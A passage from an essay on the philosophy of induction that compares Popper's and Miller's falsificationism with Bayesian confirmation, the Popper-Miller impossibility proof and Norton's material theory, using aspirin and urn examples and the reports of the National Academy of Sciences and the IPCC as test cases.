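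Miller's point about criticism does not help with the two aspirin conjectures either. Criticism works by finding a contradiction, and Midnight contradicts neither itself nor any observation so far. If someone asks tonight what is wrong with believing Midnight, a consistent follower of Miller has to reply that so far nothing is, unless she first accepts a theory that conflicts with it. Steady is such a theory, but someone who first accepts Midnight can use the same conflict to reject Steady.

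This makes the preference for criticized theories look arbitrary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that on Miller's view a person could declare any unrefuted theory true, even a minimal version of astrology, without breaking any rule of reason. Miller relies on people's interest in the truth to stop them being frivolous, but the article says he does not explain how to recognize frivolity. It suggests that a theory can be preferred for good reasons unrelated to its probability, such as explaining more or solving problems better. Lester also thinks that a theory that has survived great scrutiny can be a "critically-preferred conjecture", unlike one that nobody has tested.

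Those are real reasons, so the preference is not arbitrary for someone who wants explanations. Schramm's discussion of chess suggests why it may still be arbitrary for someone who wants predictions. Popper and Miller compare the rules of scientific method to the rules of a game. But the rules of chess only determine how the pieces move and what counts as winning, and a player can obey all of them and lose every game. A coach who recommends an opening has to claim that it improves the player's chance of winning. Similarly, someone who recommends well-criticized theories for predicting tomorrow's headache has to claim that they improve the chance of a true prediction, and Popper's account of corroboration gives no grounds for that claim.

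### Does "risky" already assume induction?

Norton argues that induction is hidden in Popper's account of tests as well as in his advice about action. Popper counted a successful prediction as corroboration only if it was risky, meaning that without the new theory we should have expected a result that would have refuted that theory. But working out what we should have expected requires a rational prediction from an older theory, and according to Salmon, Popper cannot explain what makes a prediction rational. If nobody in 1919 had any reason to expect starlight to bend less than Einstein predicted, it is hard to see why his prediction was risky.

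A follower of Popper can answer that a prediction is risky if it conflicts with what an accepted rival theory implies. Astronomers didn't need a reason to believe either Newton's or Einstein's theory to deduce that the two disagreed about the shift in starlight. This answer seems to be enough to explain why the eclipse prediction was risky.

The answer works less well when scientists repeat a test. The first person ever to take aspirin for a headache tested it fairly severely, while the next person to take it will hardly test it at all. Popper's formula for severity gives this result if we fill in suitable figures:

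severity = P(relief, if aspirin always works) / P(relief, on background knowledge alone).

The numerator is always 1. If background knowledge gave the first success a probability of 0.1, the severity of that test was 1/0.1 = 10. If it gives the next success a probability of 0.999, the severity is 1/0.999, or about 1.001. But the denominator has risen only because aspirin worked in earlier cases, and raising it for that reason is an induction. If earlier successes gave no reason to expect the next one, the probability would stay at 0.1, and the millionth tablet would be as severe a test as the first.

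The remaining option is to say that background knowledge now includes Steady, as a conjecture people have accepted for the time being. It then follows by deduction that the next tablet will work, so taking it is not a severe test. This avoids the induction. But someone who had accepted Midnight instead would regard tomorrow's tablet as a very severe test of Steady, so people have to choose between the conjectures before they can agree on which tests are severe.

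Reichenbach thought that scientists also rely on induction when they decide what to test next. After a refutation, they could try any of a huge number of new theories, and he argued that they find the promising ones by judging which are more probable. Miller's general reply to such objections is that critics look for places where scientists have to guess, and then either call the guesses inductions or complain that nobody has justified them. This is a reasonable answer to Reichenbach, because a bad guess about what to test usually wastes only some time, but it doesn't work well against Norton, because the severity of a test is part of what Popper meant by corroboration.

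### What each side still has to explain

Miller and Frederick can consistently reject induction if they accept that there is no reason to prefer either Steady or Midnight until tomorrow. They then have to explain why nearly everyone, including followers of Popper, would think it unreasonable to throw away the aspirin tonight. Musgrave can say it is unreasonable, provided he first explains why Steady has withstood criticism better than Midnight. He also has to explain how a theory's survival can make it reasonable to expect further success without positively supporting the theory.

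Salmon does not answer the corresponding question for his own side in *Rational Prediction*. He argues that science is "inevitably inductive", but this does not show that induction is rational, and he mentions the Humean sceptic without refuting him. The two conjectures are a problem for him too, because every past success of aspirin is an instance of both. Lester goes too far when he argues that the idea of support is refuted if the same evidence can support theories that contradict each other. A large footprint under a window can support suspicions against two different men with large feet, even if only one of them was there. But an inductivist still has to explain why the evidence should make us expect what Steady predicts.

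Salmon's teacher, Reichenbach, had offered the kind of vindication Salmon asked of Popper. He compared scientists to a man who wants to fish in an uncharted part of the sea. He does not know whether there are any fish, but he should cast his net, because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. Norton objects that the man may have something to lose, for instance if he could find food another way. He also thinks the comparison misdescribes scientists, who use induction because they trust it, not because they are desperate. Reichenbach's argument has much the same weakness as Watkins's claim that there is nothing else to go on. It also does not help with a particular decision, since Reichenbach's rule concerns the frequency of successes over a long series of trials, and the woman wants to know about tomorrow. In Norton's view, Reichenbach and Popper both got stuck because they assumed that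 induction must follow universal rules, and the problem disappears if particular facts about each subject license the inferences instead.

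## Can evidence give a theory positive support?

Popper's critics think evidence can count in favour of a theory as well as against it. On the best-known account, Bayesianism, evidence supports a theory by making it more probable. Popper and Miller tried to prove in 1983 that this kind of support is never inductive. Norton offers an alternative to both Popper and Bayesianism. He doubts that any universal rule, including a rule of probability, explains how evidence works, and he appeals to particular facts instead.

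### Bayes' theorem

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree, so a person might be 80 per cent confident in a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most of them accept two rules. A person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. And when she learns *e*, her new degree of belief in a hypothesis *h* should be the probability she previously gave *h* on the supposition that *e* is true. Bayes' theorem gives that probability:

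P(*h* given *e*) = P(*h*) × P(*e* given *h*) / P(*e*).

P(*h*) is the prior probability and P(*h* given *e*) the posterior. The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1764, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* says Bayes may have written the essay in direct response to Hume.

Suppose that a physicist in 1919, waiting for Eddington's photographs, starts with the invented figures in the second column.

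| Possibility | Before the eclipse | If the shift is as large as Einstein predicted | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein is right | 10% | 67% | 0% |
| Einstein is wrong, but the shift is that large anyway | 5% | 33% | 0% |
| Einstein is wrong, and the shift is not that large | 85% | 0% | 100% |

If the shift is as large as Einstein predicted, the physicist rules out the last possibility and scales up the other two until they add up to 100 per cent. The formula gives the same answer, 0.10 × 1/0.15 = 0.67.

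The right-hand column shows a refutation. Einstein's theory gives this result a probability of zero, so the formula multiplies the prior by zero, and the posterior is zero however high the prior was. Refutation is therefore the extreme case of a rule that also covers weaker unfavourable evidence. If the photographs had a 1 per cent chance of giving the wrong result, whether the theory was true or false, an unfavourable result would reduce the theory's probability from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and later evidence could raise it again. No evidence can raise a probability from zero, so it is unwise to assign a theory zero because of a fallible report.

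The theorem multiplies the prior by P(*e* given *h*)/P(*e*). This ratio is Popper's measure of the severity of a test, except that he explicitly mentions background knowledge. In the example the ratio is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If the physicist had already been 90 per cent sure of the larger shift, the ratio would have been only 1.1, and success would have raised the theory's probability from 10 to 11 per cent. Popper and the Bayesians therefore largely agree about which tests are worth passing, but they disagree about whether passing one makes a theory any more probable.

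### Where the priors come from

Subjective Bayesians let people start from any prior probabilities that obey the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free of bias. They usually ask people to follow the principle of indifference, which means spreading their confidence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to. But people can often list the possibilities in more than one way, and an even spread over one list can be uneven over another.

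Suppose someone draws balls from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions, putting each ball back before drawing again. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every proportion as equally probable beforehand. Carnap later described a whole family of rules that includes Laplace's. If *w* of the first *N* balls were white, then

P(next ball is white) = (*w* + *k*)/(*N* + 2*k*),

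where *k* is a positive number. Laplace's rule sets *k* at 1, and a larger *k* means slower learning.

| Balls drawn so far | *k* = 1 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 90 white | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10,000, of which 9,000 white | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

More draws bring the first two columns together, but someone can always choose a *k* so large that the evidence has hardly any effect. Someone who treats every sequence of colours as equally probable learns nothing from the draws. After a million white balls in a row, she still gives the next ball a probability of one half of being white. Like Laplace, she spreads her prior evenly, but over sequences instead of proportions.

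Laplace's prior lets a Bayesian learn about the next ball but not about a universal law. After 100 white balls in 100 draws, it gives the next ball a 99 per cent chance of being white, but gives the next 10,000 only a 1 per cent chance of all being white. It gives zero probability to every future ball being white, and no number of white balls can raise that. A Bayesian who wants evidence to support a law has to start by giving the law a probability above zero. Popper held that every universal law has a probability of zero, and if he was right, no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' theorem.

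The woman with the headache faces the same difficulty. Steady and Midnight both gave every past success of aspirin a probability of 1, so the theorem multiplies their priors by the same number. If she began by thinking Steady a thousand times more probable than Midnight, she still thinks so, and a neighbour who began with the opposite opinion still holds it. Hume's question therefore returns as the question of what reason anyone has to begin with priors like hers. Answering that such priors have served people well so far would be circular.

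The philosopher Colin Howson accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that inductive reasoning is "justified to the extent that it is sound ...". Bayes' theorem works like a logic, in that people can use it to work out what to conclude from their assumptions and observations, but they have to supply the assumptions themselves. This is still more than Popper could offer, because someone who starts out expecting regularities can use the theorem to work out how much each new observation should change her mind. But a follower of Popper can fairly describe her prior as a conjecture and the rest of her reasoning as deduction.

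### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, offered an argument that does not depend on anyone's choice of priors. They measured the support that *e* gives *h* by the rise in its probability, P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*), and split *h* into two statements:

- *h* or *e*
- *h* or not *e*

The statements "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not *e*" are together equivalent to *h*. If *e* is false, the first requires *h* to be true, and if *e* is true, the second does. The support for *h* equals the sum of the support for these two statements.

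The statement "*h* or *e*" follows from *e*, so learning *e* raises its probability to 1. The other statement, "*h* or not *e*", is equivalent to "if *e* then *h*", and its support is

−(1 − P(*e*)) × (1 − P(*h* given *e*)).

Neither bracket can be negative, so this is never above zero. Popper and Miller regarded "*h* or not *e*" as everything that *h* says beyond the evidence. They concluded that evidence never supports what goes beyond it, and that any overall rise in the probability of *h* comes from the part of *h* that follows from *e* by deduction.

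For example, let *e* be "aspirin relieves today's headache" and *h* be "aspirin relieves today's headache and tomorrow's". Suppose P(*e*) = 0.5, P(*h*) = 0.3 and P(*h* given *e*) = 0.6.

| Statement | Probability before | Probability given *e* | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* or *e* | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| *h* or not *e* | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| *h* | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The formula gives −(0.5 × 0.4) = −0.2, as in the table. The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about what it means.

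The main reply is that "*h* or not *e*" is not what *h* adds to *e*. In the example, *h* adds the claim that aspirin will work tomorrow. That claim does not follow from "*h* or *e*", or from "*h* or not *e*", which is true if aspirin fails on both days. It follows only from the two together, so it belongs to neither part. Evidence can support this claim. If aspirin was as likely to work tomorrow as today, today's success raises the probability of success tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.6. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* gives this kind of example as the main reason philosophers have almost uniformly rejected Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence.

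The statement "*h* or not *e*" is automatically true if aspirin fails today. Its probability falls when aspirin works because that possibility has been ruled out, which has little to do with what happens tomorrow.

In 1987 Popper and Miller accepted their critics' facts but replied that the critics had not found positive support between statements with no consequences in common. "Aspirin works today" and "aspirin works tomorrow" both imply "aspirin works today or tomorrow". The support of 0.1 that success today gives to success tomorrow therefore splits into +0.3 for that shared consequence and −0.2 for the rest. Popper and Miller also challenged their critics to say what *h* adds to *e*, if not "*h* or not *e*". Their own choice has some merit, because it is the weakest statement that yields *h* when added to *e*, so it repeats nothing in *e*. Miller later remarked that the idea was far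 from original and that few people had objected to it until it threatened inductive logic. He admitted, though, that for some theories there is no weakest addition, as when the axiom of choice is added to standard set theory.

This answer fails to defend the conclusion. The woman wants to know whether success today makes success tomorrow more probable, and it does, even if the increase can be divided into a gain and a smaller loss.

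In *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, Eells (1988) also denied that the gain is purely deductive. He compared two sets of probabilities, which the table applies to aspirin.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Works on both days | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Works today only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Works tomorrow only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Works on neither day | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Success tomorrow, before today's result | 0.5 | 0.7 |
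| Success tomorrow, given success today | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Support for "today or tomorrow" | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Support for "tomorrow, or not today" | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Support for success tomorrow | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Today's success makes Anna more confident about tomorrow and Ben less confident. The statements and the logical relations between them are the same for both people, so deduction can't explain why the same evidence supports the prediction for Anna and counts against it for Ben. The difference comes from their priors. Eells argues that evidence can support a statement that follows from it even when deduction doesn't determine the amount of support.

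*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) makes a more general objection. If the support for *h* is the sum of a deductive part and an inductive part, and the deductive part, being a consequence of *h*, gets at least as much support as *h*, then the inductive part cannot be positive, however support is defined or measured. On this view, asking critics for a better split of the same kind assumes what Popper and Miller needed to prove. The essay concedes that their result exposes an oddity in measuring support by a rise in probability, since on that measure evidence can support a hypothesis and count against one of its consequences.

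Popper and Miller's suspicion was justified in one respect, since a theory that implies the evidence becomes more probable only because the evidence eliminates other possibilities. Anna thought "both days" more probable than "today only" by 3 to 2 before today's success, and she still does. A theory's success also doesn't support every part of the theory. Norton points out that Newton's mechanics made successful predictions for several centuries, but that these gave no support to Newton's assumption of an absolute state of rest.

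### Norton's material theory

A chemist who finds that one sample of pure copper melts at 1,085 °C can conclude that other samples will too. Someone who finds that one candle melts at 60 °C cannot conclude that all candles do. The two inferences have the same form, so their form cannot explain why only the first is good. The chemist can rely on the fact that samples of a pure element generally share a melting point, whereas candles contain different waxes. Similarly, a man who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on every future birthday.

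Norton has argued since 2003 that all induction works like this. In his view, no universal rule separates good inductive inferences from bad ones, and each good inference depends on facts about its own subject. He says in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that these facts cannot be combined into one system that applies everywhere. Probability has no special status in his theory. It suits the urn because someone put each ball back and drew again, but scientists need a similar reason to use it elsewhere.

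One of Norton's examples is Charles Darwin's argument from pigeon breeding. Breeders change their birds over generations by choosing which ones to breed, and Darwin inferred that the scarcity of resources does something similar in nature. Norton thinks nobody has found a general rule for good analogies that covers this case. He argues that the inference is justified because pigeons and other animals have heritable traits, and both breeders and natural conditions can affect which traits survive.

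Norton's theory also implies that the way to make an induction safer is to learn more facts. For doctors prescribing spironolactone, knowing about their patients' kidneys was a better guide than any general rule about extending trial results. Like Norton, Senn thought doctors need theories from outside the trial, but Norton adds that evidence can support those theories.

Norton claims that his view dissolves Hume's problem, since Hume's circle arises only if there is a general principle of induction to justify. Hume may have assumed too quickly that there was one. Every inductive inference could rest on some assumption without all of them resting on the same one, just as every child has a mother although no woman is the mother of every child.

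The obvious objection is that the facts need support too. The chemist's fact about elements is general, so she can support it only by another induction, which relies on further facts. Norton concedes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that there is "something like a regress" here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober thinks the regress leaves Hume's sceptical conclusion much as it was, while Samir Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a circle. Other philosophers doubt that Norton can do without general rules.

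Norton (2013), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, replies that the objection wrongly assumes science is a hierarchy, with bare observations at the bottom and each layer of knowledge resting on the one below. A mature science is more like a tangled network, in which every claim, including the facts that license inferences, has support from elsewhere in the network. He allows that people in a young science adopt some claims provisionally, before they have much evidence for them. These claims are much like Popper's conjectures, except that Norton expects the evidence to support them eventually.

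The network explains well how scientists defend a claim when someone questions it, but it is less clear whether the network answers Hume. If someone added "until midnight tonight" to every general fact in chemistry and physiology, the altered facts would support one another as well as the originals do, and every observation so far would fit both networks. Norton can say that the woman's inference about aspirin is good because the original facts are true and the altered ones are not. That may be correct, but it does not give her a way to tell before midnight which facts are true.

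### Two scientific reports

Norton thinks Popper's greatest failing is that his account does not describe what successful scientists do. He looks at two cases in which scientists under attack had to explain why people should believe them.

The US National Academy of Sciences published a defence of evolution in 2008. Critics had used Popper's criterion to argue that the theory makes too few predictions to be science. The Academy responded by highlighting a successful prediction, the discovery of *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-limbed animals. But its chapter on the evidence argues from fossils, shared anatomy and DNA to particular claims about evolution, rather than describing a series of tests. Darwin had argued in a similar way, saying that a false theory could hardly explain so many kinds of facts so well. The Academy also claims much more than that evolution has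 survived testing, saying the evidence is so strong that "scientists no longer question whether biological evolution has occurred".

The other case is the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate research for governments. It draws on more than 14,000 publications and grades its main findings on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far it agrees. Likelihood is a probability. The labels overlap, and include these:

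| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls it virtually certain that the upper ocean has warmed since the 1970s, extremely likely that human influence is the main cause, and "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Popper's name appears once in the panel's report of nearly 2,400 pages, in a sentence about the values that guide science.

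A follower of Popper can accept most of the Academy's evidence and describe it differently. Comparisons of DNA could have contradicted the family tree that biologists had drawn from anatomy, so evolution survived a severe test when the two broadly agreed. It doesn't matter that the Academy presents the result as evidence for evolution instead of describing how the theory was tested. "No longer question" can mean that biologists have accepted the theory and see no reason to reopen it. Miller holds that a hypothesis, once accepted, stays accepted until it clashes with experience.

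Miller proposes that a prosecutor in a criminal trial has to deduce the defendant's guilt from premises that can withstand everything the defence says against them, but does not have to justify those premises. The Academy could be doing the same with fossils and DNA in the rest of the chapter. Miller admits that his account leaves out probability, although courts ask for proof "beyond reasonable doubt", not for a deduction. The account has the same gap when applied to science, because the Academy's evidence does not entail that humans and other primates are closely related, yet the Academy says there is no scientific doubt about it.

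Norton adds that scientists have had Popper's advice for decades, have mostly not followed it, and do not seem to have suffered for it. A follower of Popper can reply that only an inductivist has to accept this argument, because it relies on past success. That reply is fair if Popper was only giving advice, but weaker if he was also describing how science works, as he often did when he praised Einstein.

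The IPCC's confidence scale fits easily into Popper's philosophy, since one can read "high confidence" as a report that a claim has done well in critical discussion so far. The likelihood scale is much harder to fit, because the panel attaches its percentages to the findings themselves. Reading "extremely likely" as meaning that the data refute the alternatives at the 5 per cent level does not remove the difficulty, since an error rate is not the probability that a finding is true.

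A better Popperian reading treats the labels as a conjecture that at least nine in ten of the findings the panel calls "very likely" are true. People can test this, at least for forecasts, by waiting and counting the failures. But even if the forecasts turn out to be as reliable as the panel said, a government deciding whether to build a sea wall would still have to expect the next forecast to be as reliable as the earlier ones.
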